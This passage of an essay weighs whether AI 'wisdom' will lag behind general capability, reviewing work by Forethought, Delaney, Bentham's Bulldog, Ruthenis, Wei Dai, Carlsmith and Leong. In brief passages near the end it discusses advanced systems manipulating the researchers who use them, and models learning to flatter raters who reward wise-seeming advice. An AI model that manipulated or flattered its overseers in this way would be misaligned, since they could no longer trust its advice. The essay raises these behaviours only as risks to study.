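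The premise that wisdom can be brought forward in time is less clear. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that even a small speed-up can matter when AI is progressing quickly, because it can reverse the order in which a dangerous capability and its remedy arrive. One way to speed up an application is to prepare its data early. For example, someone could start collecting records of big mistakes now, so that developers can train AI systems to help people avoid such mistakes as soon as the underlying models are good enough. Forethought thinks the most obviously profitable applications might arrive only a few weeks or months sooner, while neglected ones might arrive many months or even years sooner. It finds a speed-up of decades hard to imagine for any key application.

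In the table's last column, default wisdom is only 18 at a capability of 30 but catches up completely by 50. Suppose a collection of past mistakes raised the 18 to 25. That would raise wisdom at fixed capability, as premise 3 requires, even though the gain would disappear by the time capability reached 50. So this strategy needs wisdom and capability to be separable, but only temporarily. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt likewise think that a short-lived boost can be vital if it comes at a crucial time. But if the only way to get a wise system sooner is to get a capable one sooner, the project is capabilities work again.

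Besides adoption and direction, the argument needs interventional separability at the capability levels where a shortfall in wisdom is dangerous, for as long as it stays dangerous. Temporal separability supports premise 2, because if wisdom arrives late there may be a period without enough of it, but it doesn't imply that anyone can speed wisdom up.

### When a lag is not enough

Forethought gives four reasons why understanding the world may call for different methods from building technology. Builders usually find out sooner whether something works, and they can more often use precise mathematical models. Their problems divide more easily into specialised parts, whereas forecasting and strategy require combining messy evidence from many fields. Political bias also distorts builders' conclusions less. All four have exceptions, and Forethought infers only that there may be some opportunities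 to advance understanding separately.

That caution seems right, because the cause of a lag can also make the lag hard to shorten. If AI systems are poor judges of long-range policy because nobody learns for twenty years whether a policy was good, developers who want to train better judges won't have that information either. Some of the evidence for premise 2 is therefore evidence against premise 3, and people who cite the lack of feedback as a reason to work on wisdom don't always seem to notice this.

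There may sometimes be a way around the problem. Developers have no results to train on for forecasts that reach more than a year ahead. Forethought suggests using forecasts of one to twelve months to find out which kinds of argument lead to accurate answers, then teaching AI systems to rely on them for longer forecasts. Researchers could also train a model only on old documents and have it predict events that have since happened. If such methods work, effort could shorten the lag. But arguments that do well over six months may do badly over ten years, in which case the systems would have learned to rely on the wrong ones.

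If no work can shorten the lag, the remaining options are to slow capability growth or improve the judgment of the people who decide what AI systems may do.

How slowing capability growth would help depends on why wisdom lags. Suppose each point of capability requires one more point of wisdom, and wisdom always reaches the required level one year late because experience takes time to accumulate. If capability grows by 10 points a year, the shortfall is 10 points, and halving the growth would halve it. If wisdom instead depends only on how capable the system is, as in the table, slower growth doesn't change the shortfall at each level of capability, and it makes the dangerous period last longer. Slowing down would then help only if people used the extra time well, for instance by improving oversight, or if they stopped before the shortfall became dangerous.

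Slowing down is also harder to arrange. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that anyone can speed up a useful application alone, whereas discouraging one developer from pursuing a risky technology may just leave the opportunity to another. In a reply to a comment on *AI for AI for epistemics*, one of its authors says they think slower AI development would probably reduce the risk of catastrophic philosophical mistakes. But they think even a very long pause wouldn't make that risk very low, because it is hard to know whether a society's reasoning will improve or deteriorate over decades. These difficulties are a good reason to look for something easier than slowing down, but they don't make wisdom research more likely to work.

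### Whether early systems should be wise

Oscar Delaney's *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, a runner-up in the AI Impacts competition, disputes premise 1. Delaney objects that Cotton-Barratt's definition makes wisdom almost the same as good thinking, and proposes defining it instead as "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics". The example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Delaney compares wisdom to the part of the program that was trained on vast numbers of games and picks out promising moves almost instantly, and careful reasoning to the part that searches methodically through the ways the game could continue.

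The part of AlphaGo that picks out moves can't explain its choices. People often can't explain theirs either, as when a doctor senses that a patient is in danger without knowing why. The reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones that led them to the view. Delaney worries that AI systems may for a time have better intuitions than humans about important new topics, but not be so superhuman that people should trust them blindly. During that time, Delaney would rather have a "Peter Singer AI", after the philosopher, which works out the implications of common moral intuitions in steps that people can check, than a "Dalai Lama AI", whose many insights nobody can verify. Delaney therefore thinks early systems should be smart but not wise, and humans should keep supplying the moral judgment.

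This could defeat premise 1. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an adviser that explains its reasoning makes 10 serious mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and reviewers who read the explanations catch 8 of them. Another adviser has better judgment and makes only 5 mistakes in as many decisions, but nobody can follow its reasoning, so reviewers catch none. The wiser adviser causes 5 disasters and the less wise one causes 2. If reviewers caught only 4 of the 10 mistakes, the less wise adviser would cause more disasters, 6 against 5. So the objection depends on how well people can check an argument, and on whether the argument they read is the one that produced the advice.

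Delaney admits that redefining wisdom may be moving the goalposts. Nguyen wishes the essay had asked why wisdom is appealing and whether some related property would be worth promoting in AI.

David Manley, one of the philosophers on the panel, took the objection further. He advised readers of Laine's winning essays, which connect wisdom with stored experience, to read Delaney's as a counterbalance. He agrees that if wisdom means mystery, developers may want to avoid it. But he thinks "legibly good epistemics" (roughly, reasoning that others can see is good) is crucial to wisdom in any sense that makes people want more of it. In his view, even someone who wisely follows an inherited practice knows why following it makes sense. Johnson and colleagues similarly suggest that wise metacognition would help make AI systems easier to explain.

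This is a good answer to Delaney about what the word should mean, but it doesn't settle what developers will get when they train for good judgment. Cotton-Barratt's definition concerns results, and training that rewards results could produce an adviser that avoids disasters for reasons nobody can follow. Calling that adviser unwise would not make it easier to check. Premise 1 is safer if it refers to judgment that people can inspect or have another good reason to trust, such as a long track record. But premise 3 then becomes harder to satisfy, because a project has to improve the system's judgment while keeping its reasoning legible.

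### The same argument about people

Philosophers have argued over a version of these premises about people rather than machines. In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned about cognitive enhancement, which means improving people's mental abilities by education, drugs, genetic treatment or other means. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) quotes their argument, which starts from the claim that it is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good. They argued that scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, enables ever smaller groups to kill millions. In a huge population a few people will want to do so unless humanity becomes much more moral, and they thought moral enhancement on that scale was unlikely soon. They concluded that faster progress makes things worse in one respect until effective moral enhancement arrives.

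They use "moral enhancement" to mean mainly strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, by biological means if necessary. Their argument includes rough equivalents of premises 1 and 2, with cognition in place of capability and morality in place of wisdom.

Harris disputes most of this argument. He denies that harming is easier than helping, citing a passenger who helped to stop a bomber on a flight with 290 people aboard and the vaccination programme that eradicated smallpox. Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that such rescues are possible only when many lives are already under threat and someone happens to be able to avert the threat. This is rare, whereas almost any driver could plough into a crowd today. They grant that people in rich countries could save hundreds of lives by donating money, but attribute this to special circumstances such as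 global inequality. Their case seems stronger than Harris's on this point.

Harris's more important reply is that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. Racism, for instance, usually rests on false beliefs and reckless generalisation, and education and better reasoning can correct both. If he is right, a separate programme of moral enhancement is largely redundant. And if society held back cognitive enhancement while it waited for moral enhancement, people would die of diseases that faster science might have cured.

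He adds that foolishness is a danger as well as wickedness, citing the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots, and that one could be too many. This weakens Persson and Savulescu's argument more than it weakens the case for wiser AI. Better motives won't help someone who means well and misjudges a risk, but being better at avoiding large-scale errors will.

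Persson and Savulescu reject the charge of redundancy because a person can know what is good and still not do it. They argue that realising racism is false does not remove every xenophobic reaction. Harris himself had written that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should, and it's hard to see how more knowledge would fix that. They also deny wanting to pause cognitive enhancement, since finding the means of moral enhancement may depend on scientific progress that cognitive enhancement would speed up. If cognitive means turned out to be enough, they would happily accept them. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) says that one of two main issues in the dispute is the difference between improving morality and making people more motivated to be moral.

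The problem of disguised capabilities work also arises in the debate over human enhancement. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, quote the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton, who observed that enhancement research adds to the knowledge that a malicious minority could misuse, but that stopping it would mean giving up the hope of moral progress. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that Persson and Savulescu's proposal threatens the development of moral enhancement itself.

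Carter and Gordon think the whole debate wrongly assumes that cognitive and moral enhancement are separate aims. They define cognitive enhancement as aiming at a flourishing mind, and wisdom is part of that. They give the example of Derek, who spends nearly all his time memorising sports statistics. He knows more facts than most people, but his relationships suffer and he can't make informed everyday decisions, so his mind is not flourishing. They also regard wisdom as a moral good, partly because most writers on the subject hold that nobody can be both wise and wicked. Anyone who aims at cognitive enhancement in their sense is therefore already aiming at some moral improvement.

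This shows that the aims overlap if one accepts those definitions, but it is little evidence of what an actual drug or training method would do. Derek himself gained knowledge without gaining wisdom, and a pill that improved his memory might only help him learn more statistics. Carter and Gordon's practical advice is more useful. For each proposed enhancement, they would ask how well it improves the trait in question, what else it changes, and whether it makes destructive technology more likely. Those questions apply directly to a project meant to make an AI system wiser.

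The redundancy dispute also applies to AI, but the answer may differ from one failure to another. If an AI system acts unwisely because it can't foresee the consequences, Harris's reply applies and greater capability should help. If the system drafted the hospital's referral rules even though it could have pointed out the flaw in them, it is closer to the weak-willed people Persson and Savulescu have in mind, and greater capability may not help.

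## Whether wise judgment comes by default with general capability

Premise 2, that default wisdom will fall short of required wisdom when it matters, is a prediction about systems that mostly don't exist yet. The debate over it has largely been about philosophy. Wisdom includes avoiding errors about which goal to pursue, and people get very little feedback when they make such errors. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but nobody gets similar feedback on whether the happiness of future people counts as much as that of living people. Philosophical competence, meaning skill with questions that no accepted method settles, is therefore a hard test of whether good judgment develops by default, though it is only one part of wisdom.

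### The argument from evolution

People know many things they cannot check. For example, stars that have passed beyond the edge of the visible universe presumably still exist, and the universe did not begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay that Forethought published in July 2026, the ethics writer Matthew Adelstein (under the pseudonym Bentham's Bulldog) adds harder cases. For instance, philosophers have learned that logical positivism is false, although serious thinkers once accepted its claim that unverifiable statements are meaningless.

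Evolution favored general reasoning because it helped our ancestors reproduce, not because it helped them answer philosophical questions, but people later applied the same reasoning to philosophy. Building a superintelligence may likewise require general reasoning, in which case philosophical competence might come with it even if no developer aimed for it.

The essay also uses this history to argue that AI should end up better at philosophy than people are, because developers will aim at clear thinking about important subjects more directly than evolution did. That is encouraging, but the argument depends on developers trying, so it supports funding such work at least as much as it supports waiting.

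The history is also a sample of one. Human reasoners have bodies, feel pain and grow up among other people, and nobody can rerun evolution to find out which of these made philosophy possible. Bentham's Bulldog considers a version of this worry, that a system which has never felt pain might not see what is bad about it, and replies that AI systems pick up human intuitions from human writing, so current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if this isn't enough, people could build conscious AI systems to do the moral thinking. The first half of the reply is strongest for questions humans have already answered in writing and weaker for new kinds of cases, where people would most want advice.

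More importantly for premise 2, even a sound analogy would show only that default wisdom rises with capability, not that it rises fast enough. Human reason produced both nuclear physics and moral philosophy, but philosophers are still very far from agreeing on the questions that Bentham's Bulldog thinks matter most for the long-run future.

Philosophy needs few experiments, so once AI systems do most intellectual work, it could move faster than sciences that have to wait for laboratories. That would be a reason to doubt that wisdom will lag behind capability. But experiments also catch errors, and a field without them can quickly go wrong.

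### Coherence around a wrong starting point

Bentham's Bulldog has a serious doubt about competence by default: reasoning might push a mind only towards greater coherence.

 

A mind with mistaken starting points could reflect for a very long time and end up with beliefs that fit together perfectly but are still wrong.

Suppose one thinker starts with the principle that only beings who can make promises matter morally, but also feels strongly that babies matter. This conflict gives the thinker a reason to drop the principle. A second thinker starts with the principle alone and can apply it to babies, animals and people with severe dementia without ever meeting a contradiction. Greater intelligence would only help this thinker apply it more thoroughly. Both may reason equally well, but the second would never discover that anything was missing by checking for consistency.

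The hospital managers were better off than that, because although they started with a bad measure, the patients they turned away kept getting sicker, and somebody could have counted them.

Bentham's Bulldog also thinks general superintelligence might bring philosophical ability with it, because the intuitions that make a mind accurate on questions with checkable answers might be good intuitions in general. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't make that mistake. The essay reaches no verdict, so it is better evidence that competence by default is possible than that it is likely.

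### Wisdom as a way to save effort

In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning entry in the AI Impacts competition, Thane Ruthenis argues from efficiency. Ruthenis describes philosophical reasoning as the search for an ontology that divides some part of the world into pieces people can study separately. Thinking in terms of molecules, for example, lets chemists work without knowing any psychology. A bad ontology fails to carry over from one case to the next. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, but metals gain weight when they burn, so phlogiston had to have negative weight in metals and positive weight in other materials.

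Planning takes less computation with good ontologies, so any mind with limited computing power has a reason to look for them, whatever its goals. Ruthenis concludes from this that an efficient general intelligence would become a competent philosopher.

Ruthenis gives wisdom a formula. Let *X* be an action and *Y* the outcome it causes. Planning runs backwards, from the outcome somebody wants to the action that would bring it about, which Ruthenis writes as *Y* → *X*. Wisdom takes that whole way of planning and predicts what will happen to someone who uses it:

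(*Y* → *X*) → *Y*

For the hospital managers, *Y* was a shorter average wait and *X* was a tighter referral rule. A wise manager would have predicted that the habit of basing decisions on average waiting time would drive away the patients who wait longest.

Wisdom takes a lot of thinking because it uses other reasoning as its input and often requires looking at a whole class of similar plans. People usually acquire it only after long experience of a subject. But Ruthenis thinks a mind could work it out from a good enough model of the subject, with no practical experience, and that superhuman systems would do so faster than people. If so, Aristotle's remark that nobody expects practical wisdom from the young would describe a limitation specific to humans.

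The argument is persuasive for errors that get in the way of a system's own goals, because long-range planners achieve less when they make such errors and so have a reason to learn to avoid them. It applies much less to errors in the goals themselves. A system that maximises a company's profits may gain nothing by working out whether its goal is worth having.

Ruthenis also doubts that a wise system would make up for its operators' lack of wisdom. Suppose they tell it to solve world hunger. It could distribute food the way they are picturing, or the way they would have chosen after some thought. It could warn them that the sudden activity might alarm other governments, or refuse until they understood more philosophy. Being wise about how to obey doesn't determine which of these it should do. Someone has to design it to question commands, and the designers would already need some philosophical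 competence to be convinced of that. So even if wisdom in AI systems comes by default, the people and systems together may still act unwisely.

### Capacity, disposition and timing

Carlsmith treats it as almost true by definition that sufficiently advanced AI will have the capacity for wise judgment. A system that is better than humans at everything is better at philosophy too, and a superintelligence would know how people would extend their ethics to a strange new case. But this doesn't establish the order in which skills will develop. Carlsmith accepts this, noting that people will want help with safety research from systems that are not yet superintelligent, and that getting philosophical skill early may take specialised data and a lot of tedious work.

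Carlsmith worries more about disposition, partly because some philosophical questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, people who share the same values might refine them in different ways and so disagree about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. They may still care a great deal that an AI system refines those values their way, even though they can't fully describe how they do it. Making the system more capable would help it predict their conclusions, but would not by itself make it adopt them.

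Bentham's Bulldog is mostly thinking of truths that a good enough reasoner could find. If Carlsmith is right about even part of ethics, teaching that part would be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching mathematics, and a system that reasons superbly could still reach conclusions its makers would reject on reflection.

Carlsmith also gives reasons to think that AI systems often need only modest wisdom. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether some remark was dishonest, usually without serious consequences. An AI system that is unsure about such a question can often ask. It also doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that a system should not kill people or lie about its motives. Very good judgment is needed mostly in a few situations, chiefly those where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

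### Why philosophy might lag

In early 2024, image models that did most things well still drew hands with missing fingers, extra fingers or two thumbs. Wei Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* uses this as a warning. Hands are hard to learn because they take so many poses and other objects often hide part of them. Most hands in the training images were also tiny, and hands made up too little of the data for much of a model's capacity to go toward drawing them.

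Dai finds similar problems in philosophy. Good examples are scarce, a lot of unhelpful writing is labeled "philosophy", and all philosophy, good or bad, is a small share of what models learn from. But developers had three advantages with hands that they lack with philosophy. They could take more photographs, they understood anatomy, and anyone could spot a bad hand at a glance.

Image models have since learned to draw hands. This doesn't refute the analogy, because Dai had said at the time that hands were not a very hard problem in the longer run, for those three reasons. The success fits that prediction but doesn't test the one about philosophy. It also isn't clear evidence for improvement by default, because people were working on hands in particular, and some had built separate programs to repair them in finished images. It does show that a glaring weakness can disappear within a few years,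 so a model's present weakness at philosophy is poor evidence of a permanent one.

Recognising good philosophy is harder partly because philosophers disagree about what it is. A commenter on Dai's post imagines a model that writes like Jacques Derrida. Philosophers in the analytic tradition would call its work bad philosophy, and some of Derrida's admirers would say the same of a model that wrote like an analytic philosopher. Dai's partial answer is to first understand what people in both traditions are doing. If there isn't time for that, Dai expects developers to choose training data by their own taste.

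Dai adds that apparent progress could be worse than none. Hardly anyone trusted AI systems with philosophy at the time, so their mistakes did little harm. If the systems came to sound much better than they were, more people would rely on them and would be hard to dissuade.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as one science among others, with methods that differ from those of the other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from each other. If he is right, whatever automates mathematics and theoretical physics should also help automate philosophy.

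Lukas Finnveden's 2024 article for Forethought makes a broader case, which covers forecasting, policy and strategy as well as philosophy. Of the four differences it lists between understanding the world and building technology, slower feedback is the closest to Dai's complaint. Another is that precise models are rarer. Nobody can calculate when a coalition government will collapse the way an engineer can calculate the load on a bridge. Understanding the world is also less modular, which might favour AI. Forecasting a war means combining economics, military history and knowledge of the leaders involved, and a language model has read about all of them, while most human experts have not. The effect of politics, the fourth difference, is harder to guess. A company with customers across the political spectrum has a reason to train its models to be evasive about the questions on which governments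 most need candid advice.

Finnveden also observes that it is much easier to tell that somebody has built a powerful technology than that they have correctly forecast whether releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe. Developers train on what they can measure, so this alone could make AI better at building technologies than at forecasting their effects. Developers might also overlook a skill that a system already has. An AI trained to predict share prices might develop excellent methods for understanding the world, but its developers would see only its price predictions.

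Commercial incentives probably widen the gap. Customers notice at once when code doesn't run, but the benefit of avoiding a strategic error may take ten years to appear, and people may never find out about it. Human institutions set a discouraging precedent. Finnveden thinks forecasters who state probabilities and keep score have useful methods, yet few organisations have adopted them. Finnveden guesses that this is because the methods don't help outsiders enough to beat experienced professionals, and because professions change slowly. AI forecasting should spread more easily, because AI developers already score their systems numerically. There may therefore be some demand for better judgment, even if it is weak.

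Some people are trying to build wise judgment into AI rather than waiting to see whether it comes with general capability. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a system that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing to supply philosophical judgment quickly enough for real decisions. It coordinates AI tasks that look up sources, construct arguments and examine objections, and it records each argument's premises so that later inquiries can challenge them. The working prototype uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises but not that the premises are true, so the worry about coherence remains.

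In *AI for Philosophy*, David Strohmaier (2026) expects AI systems to eventually drive a significant share of philosophical research, making philosophy capital-intensive. If he is right, philosophical competence may arrive roughly when somebody pays for it, rather than by default with general capability.

### Uneven skill in 2026

AI progress in 2026 has been very uneven. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well coding agents did the company's own research tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring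 a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues describe frontier models that match experts at many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. They argue that developers should measure each model's strengths and weaknesses.

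The mathematical result fits the idea that AI does well where work is easy to check and badly where it is hard to check, since a proof is about as easy to check as anything. The 25% figure fits much less well. Code that serves a model to users either works or crashes, and engineers can time how fast it runs. Something other than poor feedback, perhaps the intricacy of such software, must explain much of the difficulty.

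The estimates by task length show how a gap can look permanent by one measure and temporary by another. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The gap hardly changed, going from 10 percentage points to 11. But if success on the shorter tasks rose steadily, it passed 35% around the beginning of July, so success on the longer tasks was only a little over three months behind in October.

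None of this is evidence about wisdom yet. OpenAI's measure would count perfect code as a success even if it was for a system that nobody should release, and an agent that failed at the code might still have given excellent advice about the release. Uneven skill shows that a model can be far better at one thing than another, which makes a wisdom lag more plausible, but it doesn't show that wisdom is one of the things that lag. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development, but that could be because they supply judgment or just because they fix code.

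The mathematical result challenges Ruthenis's prediction. Ruthenis defined general AI as a system that can discover new abstractions in any environment, and held that language models can't do this because they only reuse abstractions that humans worked out. On this view, systems that can't discover new abstractions would be poor philosophers but also unlikely to threaten human survival unless people misused them. If the OpenAI model settled Erdős's conjecture without new abstractions, then a system can be extraordinarily capable without what Ruthenis means by philosophical ability, and that ability could lag further behind capability, and more dangerously, than Ruthenis allows. If settling it required new abstractions, current systems should already be showing philosophical competence.

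It is hard to tell whether AI's philosophical skill is keeping pace with its general capability. Bentham's Bulldog places current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students in philosophy, but this is one writer's impression. Expert panels have problems too. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports on a three-year study in which 16 philosophers assessed anonymised answers to philosophical questions. As they came to recognise the formal competence of AI, they also narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have unfairly changed their standard because AI was meeting it, or good imitations may have taught them what had mattered all along. Either way, ratings from different years of such a study don't share the fixed standard needed to tell whether philosophical skill keeps pace with capability.

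### Whether judgment transfers

Much of the disagreement is about whether good judgment on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, has a plan that depends on it carrying over, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks this plan is arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. For example, one might give more weight to intuitions and another to simple theories. Developers would test which system does best at mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask it philosophical questions.

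The plan could select the wrong system. Suppose a system with one constitution always prefers the simplest theory that fits the data, while a system with another holds on to strong intuitions about particular cases. The first might well win at physics, where intuition is often misleading, but in ethics it might adopt a one-line theory and discard the intuitions that were the only evidence against it. Two systems could also tie on every checkable question and disagree about ethics, and the contest would then give no reason to choose between them. The copies of BERT had a similar problem on a small scale, since they scored about the same on the standard test but differed greatly on another kind of sentence.

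There are also reasons for optimism. Carlsmith suggests that much of philosophy may simply extend clear reasoning, logic, respect for evidence and a preference for simple theories, all of which are useful elsewhere. A system that learned these habits in science could also use them in ethics.

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes an "escalating ladder". Readers can recognise a great philosopher's work as good without being able to match it. Human philosophers could therefore train AI systems somewhat better than themselves, those systems could assess the next generation, and so on. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought, doubts that this repeated self-evaluation works well enough. Recognising quality isn't always easier than producing it. For example, confirming that a chess move is the best can take as much calculation as finding it. Errors may also build up. If each round independently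 had a 90% chance of being a real improvement, there would be about a 12% chance that twenty rounds in a row were all improvements. Comparing several independently trained systems would catch some errors, but not those they had all learned from the same human writing.

The dispute narrows if we separate questions that have an empirical answer from those that don't. In an online debate with Will Aldred, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, another participant called skill at answering the first kind "weak" philosophical competence. One such question is whether a proposed AI system would do something that well-informed people would regard as terrible. Nobody can safely test that directly, but researchers can set up small cases in which they know the answer and see which training methods do well. The skill would also be useful for many tasks. For these reasons, the participant expected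 systems to have some of it by the time they approached strong superintelligence, but made no claim about questions such as what morality fundamentally is.

Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between forecasting and ethics. Grading shorter-range or older forecasts can partly make up for the missing feedback on long-range ones, but ethics has nothing comparable to grade. Philosophers may reach a consensus, but that wouldn't settle whether it is correct.

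Many large-scale errors are empirical, such as accidentally releasing an engineered virus or misjudging how a rival government will react, and anyone can see their consequences afterwards. There is a reasonably good case that the wisdom to avoid these errors comes by default with general capability, provided that developers find enough similar cases to learn from and people survive the early mistakes. For errors about which goals are worth pursuing, optimists rely mostly on the analogy with evolution and the hope that good habits carry over.

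### How late is too late

Aldred put the chance that superintelligence will be philosophically competent by default at 30 or 40%. This estimate assumed that developers had already made AI systems try to do what their operators want. It also set a fairly low bar for competence, which was that a system would not cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. Aldred based the estimate partly on OpenAI's o1, which had improved on earlier models far more in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus, than in free-response writing. But o1 is a 2024 model, and its pattern of strengths may be a poor guide to current models.

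Newer estimates concern different questions. In 2026 Bentham's Bulldog gave odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. That is a stricter standard than Aldred's, but it allows for any amount of deliberate effort and any length of time. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks AI systems will likely at least get closer to the right answers than humans do. These estimates are all compatible, so the difference between 60% and 30 or 40% isn't evidence that opinion has shifted towards competence by default.

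In a 2026 interview with Wei Dai, Forethought discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag *dangerously* behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. A lag is not necessarily dangerous. If philosophical competence arrives a year after superhuman engineering, the damage depends on how people use the engineering in the meantime.

Carlsmith thinks governments can put off some decisions, such as those about the ethics of colonising space, until they have wise advisers. Developers could therefore first build systems that reliably follow instructions, then use them to work out how to build systems fit for the harder questions. But this requires people to leave those decisions open, and a government may not want to wait if it fears its rivals will claim the best territory first.

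The problem of manipulation can't be left until later in the same way. Advanced systems will be able to manipulate the researchers who use them, including those trying to make later systems wiser. Crude lies are easy to classify, but it is much harder to say where honest persuasion ends when one party can predict the other's reaction to every possible wording. A skilfully manipulated person may feel well advised. Carlsmith argues that superintelligent systems would have to extend the concept of manipulation to cases people cannot understand, and be disposed to do so in ways people would endorse. They would need to be able to do this by the time people started relying on them, so it would not help if the ability arrived by default a few years later.

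## What training for wiser judgment does to capability

If AI systems need a sound grasp of manipulation by the time people start relying on them, somebody may have to train for it instead of waiting. That again raises Cotton-Barratt's question of whether this is all just capabilities work. It is if wisdom depends only on capability. But a real project is more likely to add some wisdom directly and some capability as a side effect, and whether it helps depends on how much of each it adds.

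### When spillover cancels the gain

Suppose a project adds *w* points of wisdom at fixed capability, its direct gain, and also raises general capability by *c* points, its capability spillover. (In the earlier formula *w* stood for a slope, but from here on it means the direct gain.) For each extra point of capability, required wisdom rises by *r* points and default wisdom by *d* points. The spillover therefore raises the requirement by *rc* and brings *dc* points of default wisdom with it, so

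change in shortfall = *c*(*r* − *d*) − *w*

The project reduces the shortfall only if *w* is greater than *c*(*r* − *d*).

In a made-up example, required wisdom rises by 1.0 point for each point of capability and default wisdom rises by 0.6, so each point of capability spillover cancels 0.4 points of the direct gain in wisdom. Two teams each train an adviser to ask what a target is for before drafting rules to meet it, and both achieve a direct gain of 2 points. One team's training affects little besides this kind of decision, while the other's teaches a general habit of checking that also improves the system's code and mathematics.

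| Training | Direct gain *w* | Spillover *c* | Total rise in wisdom (*w* + 0.6*c*) | Rise in required wisdom (1.0*c*) | Change in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2 | 3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | −0.8 |
| Broad | 2 | 6 | 5.6 | 6.0 | +0.4 |

The broad training makes matters worse even though it produces the higher wisdom score. A test before and after training measures the total rise in wisdom, including the part that comes by default with extra capability, so a funder who compared only those totals would choose the wrong project.

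Equivalently, the total has to exceed *rc*. This form is easier to apply because it doesn't require knowing *d*. But nobody has measured *r* either, and both scales have arbitrary units, so for now the condition is mainly a reason for researchers to report the change in capability alongside the change in wisdom.

If default wisdom keeps pace with the requirement, *r* − *d* is zero and spillover does not increase the shortfall. Someone who expects this therefore has little reason to object to spillover on these grounds, but might still object that faster progress leaves institutions less time to adapt.

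If the developer would have made the same capability improvement a month later anyway, the spillover brings the added requirement forward by only a month.

### Technology coupling

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology tends to lead to another. The second technology may be a necessary step towards the first, or an application so obvious that somebody is bound to build it. His example is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in great detail and running a copy of it in software. An emulation might be safer than other advanced AI because it would start out with human motives. But the research would also teach people a lot about how brains work, and somebody might use that knowledge to build brain-inspired AI without human motives before anyone had finished an emulation.

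Besides asking whether a technology would be good to have, one has to ask what people must build first and what they will build next. A wise adviser might have to start from a very capable model, or a method invented for advisers might work just as well for agents that do something dangerous.

A before-and-after test on one model can miss the second kind of coupling. Suppose researchers find a way to train a model on questions that have no answer key, use it only for ethical advice, and see no change in the model's benchmark scores. For that model, *c* is zero. But if they publish the method and other developers apply it to scientific research, the project will still have sped up AI capability.

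### The case for weaker models

Leong gives the most optimistic account of spillover. In Leong's "wisdom explosion", each gain in wisdom makes the next one easier, because a wiser group is better at telling whose advice to take and which of its assumptions to question. Starting this process might not take much wisdom. Leong thinks it depends less on being wise than on not being too ideological to escape a bad set of ideas.

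If Leong is also right that fairly weak models could be wise, a wisdom explosion might come before an intelligence explosion and need less capabilities research. Smaller models might be easier to control, though Leong calls this "plausible, but unclear".

Leong concedes in a footnote that the reasoning model o1 was a sign that computation spent while answering would matter more in future. This seems a bigger problem than its place in a footnote implies. We would want a careful adviser to think for longer, reconsider and check, and reasoning models use the same habits to solve mathematics problems.

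Leong's comparison with wise people who aren't brilliant is also weaker than it looks, because a weak language model may lack some abilities that those people all share. Someone of ordinary intelligence who gives excellent advice still has decades of experience and can follow a conversation, remember what happened last year and notice inconsistencies in a story. Nearly all adults have these abilities, so differences in wisdom between them may depend on other things.

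How capable an adviser needs to be may also depend on the capability of the systems it assesses. An adviser built on a weak model might easily spot the flaw in a one-page referral rule. But if a much stronger system has written all of the hospital's scheduling software, the adviser may not understand the software well enough to see whom it excludes. Building a weak adviser has little spillover into capability, but people most need advice about what stronger systems are doing.

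The process could also run in reverse. A group that is bad at judging whose advice is good will choose poor advisers, who will then help it choose worse ones. Leong cites "garbage in, garbage out" as a reason to think reckless developers would struggle to start a wisdom explosion, but responsible developers can also misjudge who is wise.

How much training for wisdom spills over into capability will depend on the training method. Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, prefers imitation. A developer would fine-tune separate models on the writing and recorded reasoning of different people it considers wise, and decision-makers could consult several of these models. The more common approach is to reward advice that human raters judge wise, but raters find wisdom very hard to evaluate, so the model may learn to flatter them. It is much easier to check whether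 a model accurately imitates a living person, because the developer can ask that person.

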